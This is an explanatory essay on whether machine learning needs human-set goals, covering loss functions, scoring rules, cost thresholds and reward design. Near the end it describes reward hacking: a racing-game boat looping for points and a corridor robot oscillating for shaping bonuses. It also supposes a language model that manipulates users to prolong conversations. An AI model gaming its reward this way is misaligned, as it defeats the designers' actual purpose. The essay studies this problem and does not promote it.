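# Whether machine learning needs goals specified by humans

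## The claim that machines get their goals from people

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that improve through experience. The program adjusts itself using examples or trial and error, so the programmer doesn't have to work out the right response to every case beforehand. A measure determines which adjustments are kept, and in most systems a person chose that measure, such as the number of wrong answers or the points in a game. It seems to follow that a learning machine can pursue only what people put into it, but researchers have disagreed about this since at least 1960, when two of them debated it in the journal *Science*.

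### The exchange of 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He thought this belief gave people false comfort, because they inferred from it that they could always correct the machines they made. His main evidence was the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM, which could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. Wiener granted that the program judged positions by a fixed list of factors, but it adjusted the weights of those factors itself, and its tactics could surprise everybody.

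A machine's surprising behavior is dangerous when people cannot step in soon enough. Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, be able to understand any machine they build, but they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points at the cost of the country if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country's people want. Wiener advised that people who cannot interfere in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a ...".

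Samuel replied in September, in a piece excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that the machine's apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who believes otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's.

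Wiener and Samuel disagree less than the tone suggests. In Wiener's bottle factory, the trouble starts precisely because the owner gave the machine a purpose, but Wiener denied that giving it a purpose lets the owner control what follows. Samuel's formula is broad enough to cover this case. If the programmer wrote the rules by which the program learns, then everything it learns follows from those rules, including results that he neither wanted nor could have predicted. Samuel is probably right if his formula is read this broadly, but that does not save the factory owner from bankruptcy. Samuel's closing dilemma is weaker, since plenty of scientists accept that human action is mechanical in the relevant sense and would not see that as a refutation.

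Samuel held to his view. In comments drafted in March 1981 on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and blamed human failings for what Wiener had blamed on the computer. He countered by quoting Wiener's own statement from 1952 that the machine's dangers were those of human stupidity in material form, not of an independent will. Samuel thought this conclusion still stood.

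A third position appeared in the same year as the quarrel. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He wanted this for practical reasons. He had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by looking things up, converting figures and plotting graphs, which a machine could do for him. People would supply the goals "of course, at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. He had one estimate that the partnership would be useful for about 15 years, and remarked that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Licklider therefore treated the need for human goals as temporary, whereas Samuel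 thought it was a matter of logic.

### How a measure of success enters training

Wiener and Samuel had no standard definition of learning to use. The one that textbooks now use comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Under his definition, a program learns from experience if its performance at a task, according to some measure, improves as the experience grows. In an example from Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), the task is to play checkers, the experience is the opportunity to play against itself, and the measure is the percentage of games won in a world tournament. Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* teaches this definition beside a looser one, on which machine learning gives computers the ability to learn without explicit programming. The looser definition doesn't include the performance measure that Mitchell's requires.

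Engineers write the measure as an objective function, a formula that scores a learning system. Training keeps the changes that raise the score, or those that lower it if a lower score is better. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe an objective function as an expression of how well a model reaches an objective that a human has specified. There are several kinds of objective function, and their names vary with the training method.

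A loss function measures the error of a model's outputs on data, and training adjusts the model to reduce this error. For example, a model might predict taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a single number, w. The data contain two rides, one of one kilometre for 2 euros and one of two kilometres for 4 euros. If w starts at 1, the predictions are 1 and 2 euros, and the errors are 1 and 2. If the engineer has chosen the average of the squared errors as the loss, it is 2.5. The slope of the loss at this point is −5, so raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent changes w in the direction that lowers the loss, here by one tenth of the slope, so w becomes 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.625. The next step brings w to 1.75 and the loss to about 0.16, and further steps bring w closer to 2. The same procedure trains a large neural network, which has billions of adjustable numbers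 (its parameters) instead of one.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the uphill version of this idea in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he submitted in October 1960. He pointed out its great advantage, that the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. He also saw that on hard problems a small change often makes no difference to the score, so most of the landscape has no slope to follow.

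**Reward.** The taxi model needs the right fare for every ride. For many tasks, nobody has the right answers but somebody can recognise success. The learner is then an agent, a program that acts in some environment, and its policy determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Minsky gives a small example in which a Trainer rewards an animal whenever it turns right at a fork. The Trainer must be able to detect success or failure but need not know how to solve the problem. The animal turns right with probability p, and each reward changes p to qp + (1 − q), where q is a number between 0 and 1. With q = 0.9, each reward moves p a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so p rises from 0.5 to 0.55, then to 0.595, and reaches about 0.94 after twenty rewards.

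Current systems usually replace the Trainer with a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number for what happens. The policy is a large model, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over time. As in the small case, the reward is not part of the policy. The animal's policy is just the number p, so the animal would keep turning right if the Trainer left.

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates. Suppose a programmer wants a simulated robot to walk. The program generates a hundred random gaits, runs each for ten seconds, and scores it by the distance covered. It discards all but the best ten, makes ten slightly altered copies of each, and starts again. The distance is the fitness function, a score written by the programmer that determines which candidates reproduce. The method does not need the slope of this function, so it also works when the programmer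 cannot calculate it.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to reduce a loss. In this stage, called pretraining and usually the largest, the model processes a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to pieces of words). The loss is large when the word that actually follows had a low probability. With the usual formula, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, the loss is 0.7 for a word given a probability of 50 per cent and 4.6 for a word given 1 per cent. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text supplies them. But developers want the model to respond sensibly to whatever a user types, and Rudner and Toner call next-word prediction a powerful but far from perfect proxy for that.

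### Three things called "goal"

People use the word "goal" for three different things, which tends to obscure gaps such as the one between predicting words and giving sensible responses. The training objective is the score that training improves. The designer's purpose is what the people who built the system wanted from it. A learned goal is the outcome that the trained system's behaviour is organised around, which may or may not match either of the others.

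Rudner and Toner draw a similar distinction using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Their "ideal specification" is what the designer wants: the mug in its new place, within a certain time, with nothing broken. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes, perhaps with a penalty for slowness, a penalty for putting the mug in the wrong place, and some encouragement to keep away from other objects. The ideal specification corresponds to the designer's purpose, and the design specification to the training objective. Their last level, the "revealed specification", is the behaviour people observe once the robot is at work, which is close to a learned goal but not the same thing.

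The difference matters because one record of behaviour can fit several goals, or none. Suppose the robot has carried the mug from the table to the shelf a thousand times, and then somebody moves the shelf. If the robot finds the shelf and sets the mug on it, its behaviour seems to be aimed at getting the mug onto the shelf. If it lets go of the mug where the shelf used to be, it was only following a routine. Goal-directed behaviour reaches the same outcome by different routes when circumstances change, and the best way to predict it is to assume that outcome is the aim. Philosophers have also proposed stricter and looser tests. Many trained systems do not behave this way. The taxi model has a training objective, and its builder had a purpose, but it would be odd to say the model has a goal of its own.

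Much of the quarrel in *Science* comes from this ambiguity. Samuel's "intentions" could refer to any of the three. By the purpose put into the machine, Wiener means roughly the training objective, and he worries only that it will differ from the designer's purpose. He does not consider that the machine might become organised around some further outcome that nobody specified.

### Four claims

The statement that machines need human goals can therefore mean at least four things:

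1. Learning needs some criterion by which changes are kept.
2. A human must write that criterion.
3. The criterion must state the goal that the system ends up pursuing.
4. Whatever goals a machine has are its programmers' goals, or follow from them.

Claim 1 is nearly true by definition. If learning is improvement according to some measure, a program that changes without any measure does not learn. Mitchell's definition differs slightly, because his measure can lie entirely outside the program. The checkers player is measured by its results in a world tournament, which it cannot consult while it practises against itself, whereas claim 1 requires a criterion that operates during practice. Still, a program that chose which changes to keep without regard to anything connected with winning would get better at winning only by luck. Someone who denies claim 1 is most likely using "learning" to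 mean any change.

Accepting this claim also concedes very little, as Minsky saw. He imagined a comparator, a device that only picks the better of any two attempts. The comparator does not define a goal, but it does define progress if its choices are consistent (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). A programmer can then ask the machine to do the best it can in the time available. This gives the machine a criterion without anyone having described the result it should reach.

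Claim 1 can be true even if claim 2 is false. In natural selection, variations persist when their carriers leave more descendants, which is a criterion of a sort that no person wrote. In 1960, Minsky sketched a possible way for a machine to acquire a criterion that no person wrote. He added to his rewarded learner a unit that learns which signals from the environment tend to accompany the Trainer's rewards, and then issues rewards itself when those signals appear. He thought that, with suitable early training, the system should eventually be able to detach itself from the Trainer and become autonomous, and he warned that its values might then drift. The system would still learn by a criterion, but no longer one that anybody had written. A defender of claim 2 can answer that a person built the unit. Whether building the unit counts as writing the criterion is open to dispute, and claim 2 is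 much easier to defend if it does.

Claim 2 can be true without claim 3. Suppose a developer trains a language model on a next-word loss that the developer wrote, and the finished model steers its conversations towards keeping the user talking, by whatever means work on that user. A human wrote the criterion, but the criterion is about the next word and includes nothing about users or the length of conversations. Experiments would have to show whether language models acquire goals in this way, but the case is coherent, which is enough to separate the two claims.

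Wiener's bottle factory separates claim 3 from claim 4. The factory's formula was to maximize productivity, and the factory followed it, but the owner wanted to make money. Samuel could still insist that the owner specified the factory's goal. If "follow from" means only that, claim 4 is just about who wrote the formula, which claims 2 and 3 together already cover. To add anything, claim 4 must mean that the machine's goals are the programmers' own goals or means to them, but making six months of unsaleable bottles served none of the owner's goals.

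Claim 4 does not depend on claim 3 either. The next-word loss has no term for sensible answers, but a model trained on it may learn to give them, as its developers hoped. The system would then have the goal its developers intended, even though the formula did not state it. An experiment that counts against claim 3 therefore does not settle claim 4 unless someone also compares the system's goal with what its developers wanted.

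## How loss functions are chosen

In the taxi example, the engineer averaged the squares of the errors. Averaging their absolute sizes would have produced the same model, because w = 2 predicts both fares exactly. Real data almost never allow a perfect fit, so training has to allow some errors in order to avoid others, and the loss determines which.

### One data set, three best predictions

Suppose a bus was 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 minutes late on five days, and a model may give only one number as its prediction for all of them. Squared error and absolute error are two possible losses. A third is the pinball loss for the 90th percentile, which charges 0.9 for every minute by which the prediction is too low and 0.1 for every minute by which it is too high. The totals over the five days are:

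| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Pinball loss (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | **11** | 7.5 |
| 4 | **50** | 12 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 230 | 30 | **3.0** |

Squared error is lowest at 4, the mean, because one error of 6 minutes counts as much as 36 errors of one minute, so the single bad day raises the prediction. Absolute error is lowest at 3, the median. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the error on the days above it and increases the error equally on the days below it, so the total stops falling once the two sides balance. With the pinball loss, each extra minute above 4 adds 0.1 on each of four days but subtracts 0.9 on the fifth, so the total falls until the prediction reaches 10.

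Each answer is useful to someone. A bus company that wants to estimate its total delay over many days needs the mean, while a passenger with a train to catch should plan for 10 minutes. *Metrics and scoring*, from the widely used software library scikit-learn, gives a similar example. An internet provider that has promised that no interruption will last longer than a minute on 99 per cent of days should train its model with the pinball loss for the 99th percentile, because a good forecast of the average day would not show when to add capacity.

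People who compare forecasters often overlook that the ranking can depend on the loss function. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters on them. The statistician knew the process that generated the data and predicted its true mean for each day. The optimist always predicted 5, and the pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist narrowly beat her under absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist beat her under relative error, which divides each error by the forecast. She lost to the pessimist because she predicted the mean, while absolute error is lowest at the median, which for these data is less than half as large. When a forecaster with the same knowledge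 predicted the median, the absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a forecast should either disclose the loss function beforehand or name the quantity they want.

Knowing exactly which quantity to predict is not always enough to write a loss that leads to it. Conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance, is roughly the average amount lost in the worst cases. Gneiting points out that no scoring function for a single forecast reliably gives its best score to this quantity.

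### Losses derived from probability

Engineers can also derive a loss from an assumption about the data. Suppose each observed value y is the model's prediction f plus random noise, and the noise follows the normal (Gaussian) distribution with spread σ. The probability density of observing y is then

(1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−(y − f)² / (2σ²)).

The principle of maximum likelihood is to choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the noise on each observation is independent, the density of the whole data set is the product of the densities of the individual observations. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, an observation y with prediction f contributes (y − f)² / (2σ²) plus log(σ√(2π)) to the sum. If σ is the same for every observation, it doesn't affect which predictions are best, so the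 best predictions are those that minimize the sum of squared errors. Teachers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, state that choosing a normal distribution with constant variance is equivalent to choosing squared error. In the same way, choosing a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, leads to absolute error.

The argument also works for classification, where the model assigns a probability to each possible class. If it gives the correct classes of three photographs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the likelihood of the three labels is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The negative logarithm of 0.36 is 1.02, which is also the sum of the three photographs' negative logarithms, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69. This sum is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use for next-word prediction. Lecturers at the University of Cambridge describe training on it as ordinary maximum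 likelihood.

With these derivations, the engineer chooses a loss partly by checking what the data are like rather than by deciding what they want. The engineer can also postpone the choice between mean and percentile, because a fitted distribution gives both. If it is normal, the 90th percentile is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. But this only works if the probabilities are right, so the loss has to favour correct ones.

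*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts how the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a score that dishonest human forecasters could not exploit. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters who expect the outcomes to follow some distribution Q minimise their expected penalty by reporting Q, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent and reports a probability p. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming that rain is certain. Brier's score squares the difference, which makes the expected penalty 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This is 0.30 at p = 1 and falls to its minimum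 of 0.21 at p = 0.7, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe.

The logarithmic score behind cross-entropy is also strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend strictly proper rules both as losses for fitting models and for judging people's forecasts. A neural network has no private belief to misreport, so "honest" here means only that its probabilities match how often things happen. A network that achieves this has the lowest expected loss.

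Different strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose an event happens on 1 per cent of days. One forecaster always gives it a probability of 0, and another always says 15 per cent. The first does better under Brier's score, with an average penalty of about 0.01 against 0.03. The second does better under the logarithmic score, because the first forecaster's penalty is infinite as soon as the event happens. Every real model is imperfect, so mathematics can narrow the choice of rule but not settle it. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such differences in ranking persist even with unlimited data, and that people must therefore choose the rule to fit the application.

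### Training on a substitute

Many people who build a classifier care mainly about its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Gradient descent cannot improve accuracy directly. Suppose a model looking at a photograph of a cat gives "cat" a probability of 40 per cent and "dog" 60 per cent. A small change to the parameters raises the probability of "cat" to 41 per cent. The model still answers "dog", so the accuracy has not changed and its slope is zero, which is the flat landscape Minsky described in 1960. The cross-entropy, however, has fallen from 0.92 to 0.89, so its slope shows which direction is better.

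Engineers therefore train on a substitute loss and measure accuracy afterwards. Lecturers at the University of Cambridge say that, to someone interested only in accuracy, it looks as if we "pluck out of thin air" a differentiable loss and "cross our fingers". They think the real justification for cross-entropy is probabilistic. Hanneke and Yang (2012) describe a common type of substitute, the convex loss (bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the bottom), as a heuristic that makes the computation feasible. It has often worked well in practice, but it does not always yield an accurate classifier.

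A model can have a lower substitute loss than another and still be less accurate. Suppose one model sorts ten photographs into two classes and gives the right class a probability of 0.51 every time. Its accuracy is 100 per cent and its average cross-entropy is 0.67. Another model gives the right class 0.99 on nine photographs and 0.4 on the tenth, so its accuracy is 90 per cent and its average cross-entropy is 0.10. Choosing by cross-entropy would select the second model. That may well be the better choice, because the first model's probabilities are barely above chance, but the first model better meets a request for accuracy.

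### When one mistake is worse than another

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. In a medical test, missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a missed case has a loss of 9 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If a patient has a probability p of being ill, the expected loss is 1 − p for raising the alarm and 9p for staying silent. Raising the alarm therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.1. The model should raise it for a patient with a 20 per cent chance of illness, even though that patient is probably healthy. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the general formula, in which the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses.

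The costs can differ from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches just under 4 per cent.

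People make mistakes even when they fill in a table of four costs. Elkan examined a well-known German credit dataset whose cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. A bank that refuses a loan keeps the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The person who wrote the table had apparently counted the missed profit from refusing someone who would have repaid as a cost, but had not counted the profit from a repaid loan as a gain.

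If nobody states the costs, the usual threshold is 0.5, which is correct only when both mistakes are equally bad. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, which uses the same German data, says this default is most likely not optimal for the task. Elkan advises training on the data as they are, estimating probabilities, and applying the costs afterwards. This limits the choice of substitute loss, because some losses do not provide probabilities. ETH Zurich's lecture material, *Population minimizers of different loss functions*, shows that the best possible output under the hinge loss, once a standard substitute for classifiers, gives only the more likely class, whereas squared error and cross-entropy let the user recover its probability.

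Two hospitals following Elkan's advice could use the same trained model with different thresholds. The training objective would then leave out how bad a missed case is, even though the whole system's behaviour depends on that. This counts against claim 3, that the criterion must state the goal the system ends up pursuing. A person still specifies the goal, but through the threshold instead of the training objective.

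An engineer can also account for the costs of errors by changing the training data. Ling and Sheng explain that these costs are interchangeable with the proportions of each class in the data. An engineer can therefore keep every ill patient in the training set but only one in nine of the healthy ones, and then use the ordinary threshold of 0.5. In theory, this has the same effect as training on all the patients and using a threshold of 0.1. Elkan found reasons to doubt that it works as well with standard learning methods, so he prefers to adjust the decision instead.

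### How practitioners decide

Scikit-learn's advice is to use the measure that a client or competition has prescribed, and otherwise to start from the purpose of the prediction, work out which quantity serves it, and choose a matching loss for both training and evaluation. In practice, the choice has often been less systematic. In the latest of the business surveys that Gneiting collected, from 2007, 44 per cent of respondents used absolute percentage error and 9 per cent used squared error. Squared error dominated in the leading meteorology journals of 2008. Percentage error is easy to explain to a manager, but it favours low forecasts, which makes it an odd choice for a company trying to predict demand.

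Convention is just as strong in the training of neural networks. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) observed that cross-entropy was the default in the main software packages and the only loss that popular textbooks discussed for classification, but they knew of few studies that justified this. They compared cross-entropy with squared error on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, averaging five runs from different random starting points. They used published settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, but for squared error they raised the learning rate (the size of each training step), removed the final layer that turns outputs into probabilities, and rescaled the loss on tasks with many classes.

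Squared error gave equal or better accuracy on 22 of the 28 tasks. That count overstates the differences, since it includes five ties and several gaps of 0.1 percentage points. Some gaps were larger, in both directions. On one speech task, the share of wrong words fell from 10.6 to 9.8 per cent with squared error, while one vision network reached 77.0 per cent accuracy with cross-entropy and 74.6 per cent with squared error. These networks are old and small by present standards, so the study is weak evidence about which loss is better now. It is better evidence that a whole field can settle on a loss without testing the alternative. Hui and Belkin also question the usual defence of cross-entropy, that it yields usable probabilities. They cite other researchers who found that networks trained with it often produce poor measures of confidence. The mathematical guarantee of accurate probabilities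 applies at the lowest possible expected loss, which a network trained on limited data need not reach.

Engineers also choose losses for how easy they are to optimise. In their 2025 review, Waghmare and Ziegel note that all strictly proper scoring rules identify the true distribution given unlimited data, but that they differ greatly in how hard they are to compute and in what they favour when data are limited. An engineer may therefore prefer one loss to another for reasons unrelated to the model's purpose.

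Engineers make many of these choices by trial. They set aside some data for validation, train several versions of a model on the rest, and keep the version that performs best on the validation data. Hui and Belkin normally stopped training when validation accuracy had not improved for five passes through the training data, so the loss determined the direction of each step and accuracy determined when to stop.

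People also choose the validation measure, and scikit-learn offers more than forty by name. Suppose 5 of 100 patients are ill and a classifier labels everybody healthy. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, but its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers within each group (here 100 and 0 per cent), is only 50 per cent. An engineer who selects models by balanced accuracy, even just by typing its name, is judging that the interests of the 5 ill patients matter as much, taken together, as those of the 95 healthy ones.

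### Prediction without labels

In all these examples, somebody or something outside the model supplies the right answers, such as fares, diagnoses or labels for photographs. In self-supervised learning, which includes next-word prediction, the answers are part of the data. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* describes language modelling as a combination of supervised and unsupervised techniques. That description is fair because the model gets a right answer at every step, but no annotator wrote it.

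Some researchers have seen this as a way to do without human targets. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, an essay for the AI company DeepMind, argued that people design both labels and rewards, so the trainers set the limits of what a system learns. Unsupervised learning, a broader category that includes next-word prediction, would instead reward programs for learning about data "without a particular task in mind". They had a good practical argument. A label contains very little information compared with the photograph it describes, and a network trained only to name the main object may ignore the background, even if it would be useful for other tasks.

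Yet every method Graves and Clancy go on to describe has a definite task. In one, a network generates pictures and a second network learns to tell them apart from real ones. In others, a model predicts the next word, or a word missing from the middle of a sentence. Researchers chose these tasks and wrote a loss for each. They did not specify how people would use the models afterwards.

Developers also choose the training text, which can change the best prediction even when the loss formula stays the same. The effect is easy to calculate because cross-entropy is strictly proper. Suppose British texts always continue "She put the shopping in the" with "boot" and American texts with "trunk", and nothing earlier in the text shows which kind it is. If 90 per cent of the relevant training text is American, the loss is lowest for a model that gives "trunk" a probability of 0.9. If the developers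 mix the two in equal parts, the best probability is 0.5. If they filter out the British texts, the best probability for "boot" falls almost to zero.

The prediction task and its loss form a training objective, but they do not describe anything developers want the finished model to do for its users. Removing duplicates and garbled pages from the training data mostly makes training more efficient, but developers who remove abusive text because they do not want the finished model to produce it are expressing a purpose through the data rather than a formula. The mixture of data can also express a purpose, as when developers add program code because they expect users to want help with programming. If they instead set the proportions by trial, they still have to choose the score used to compare the results.

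Data can also introduce a standard that nobody intended. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants, though it is unclear how far Amazon used it. Amazon trained the model on the résumés of people it had hired. The model reproduced the gender disparity in that hiring and gave lower ratings to résumés containing words such as "women's". The loss did not have to mention gender, because past hiring decisions served as the definition of a good candidate.

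Claim 2, that a human must write the criterion, is therefore true of these systems if "criterion" means the formula and the task, but false if it also includes the right answers. Most people whose writing ends up in a training set were not trying to teach a model anything, and a model that predicts tomorrow's temperature from past readings gets its answers from a thermometer. People have chosen the formula so far, but that does not show that they have to, and researchers have had programs discover learning rules automatically. Developers fit a language model to their purpose largely outside the pretraining loss, by selecting the training text and later by using reward models trained on human comparisons.

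## How reward functions are chosen

A loss function compares a model's output with a right answer, but an agent may have to act many times before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Each action also changes the situation it faces next, so its designer has to assign a value to whole sequences of events. This is easy in chess. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) use chess as a simple case, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They point out that a task designer usually sets both the reward and how the situation is described to the agent. Most tasks have no rules that determine success, so the designer has to get the reward from somewhere else.

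### Reward over time

Researchers usually model the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for where the agent starts, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

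As the agent acts, it receives a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. The value function gives the agent's expected return from each state under a given policy.

Suppose a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. It gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 4, where the episode ends. If the robot always walks forward, the values of cells 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Each value equals the next reward plus γ (here 0.9) times the value of the next cell. Many learning algorithms repeatedly adjust their estimates towards this equality, which is how they learn that the first step is good even though it brings no immediate reward.

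The discount factor, γ, affects what the agent should do. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now is worth slightly more than a reward of 2 seven steps later. With γ = 0.99, the immediate reward is worth only about half as much as the later one. In practice, people often pick γ to make learning manageable, without asking how much the agent should value later rewards.

### Whether a reward can express any goal

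The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If this is true, a designer who can state a goal can always find a reward for it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, leaves open whether the hypothesis is true because that depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

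In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied whether a designer could convey every task to a learning agent using only Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They proved that these rewards cannot convey some tasks, such as always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

Some goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, and in each it can ring a bell or keep quiet. Alice wants it to ring in exactly one room and doesn't care which. Let y be the extra reward for ringing in the second room. Ringing only in the second room must score higher than silence in both, so y must be positive. But ringing only in the first room must score higher than ringing in both, so y must also be negative, which is impossible. Alice can solve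 the problem by adding a memory to the state that records whether the robot has already rung, because she can then reward the first ring and penalise the second.

Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists and report when none does. They applied one to random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and under nearly all settings some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. So Alice may need to know which environment Bob will act in before she can write his reward.

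The result depends on treating a task as more than one correct behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) contains a simple proof that the hypothesis holds if the goal is one fixed policy, because the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. This is of little use, since a designer who knows the right action in every state hardly needs a learning agent.

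Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a suitable reward and discount exist exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: the preference ranks any two prospects, if only as equally good.
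- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two different histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1.

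The first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility. They imply that every history has a utility, so a designer could reward the agent with the change in utility at each step, but calculating that change might require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes this requirement. The bell task violates it, because ringing in the first room reverses whether ringing in the second is good, and multiplying a difference in utility by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it.

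Some ordinary goals violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while emitting at most 10 units a day on average. Plan A makes 8 deliveries a day and emits 10 units, while plan B makes 10 deliveries and emits 14, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a daily coin toss keeps the vans in the depot half the time. Both plans then meet the limit, and the firm prefers B, which averages 5 deliveries a day against 4 for A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with limits on averages do not always fit a single reward.

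Completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared, is also open to dispute. Someone may find justice and mercy impossible to compare, which is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can encode only goals without such gaps, and recommends being open to other ways of describing what an agent should do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which Markovian rewards can express some kinds of task that people care about, including those with several objectives and those where risk matters.

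A designer can sometimes get around these limits by enlarging the state, as with the bell. But the theorem of Bowling and colleagues assumes a full set of preferences over histories, which few designers have. They usually start with a rough idea of success and an untrained robot.

### Bonuses for progress

Rewarding success alone can make learning very slow. In a corridor of a thousand cells, a robot that moves at random will rarely reach the end, so it will rarely receive any reward to learn from. Designers therefore add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

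The obvious bonus for the five-cell corridor is 0.5 for each step forward. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal then earns 1.72 in bonuses and 0.73 for arriving, for a return of 2.45. But a robot that steps back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever gets 0.5 every second step, for a return of 2.63. The best policy under this reward is to walk to cell 3, just short of the goal, and then move back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, for a return of 3.08.

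The same thing happened in a real experiment that Rudner and Toner describe. A boat in a racing video game learned to earn points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a type of bonus that avoids the problem. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they let the designer assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay a bonus for moving from s to s′ of

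F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, the potential can be minus the number of steps remaining to the goal, so cell 0 has −4, cell 1 has −3 and the goal has 0. The first step forward earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3. Stepping back to cell 0 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6.

| Route from cell 0 | Reward for arriving | Total with naive bonus | Total with shaped bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.73 | 2.45 | **4.73** |
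| Back and forth forever | 0 | **2.63** | 4.00 |

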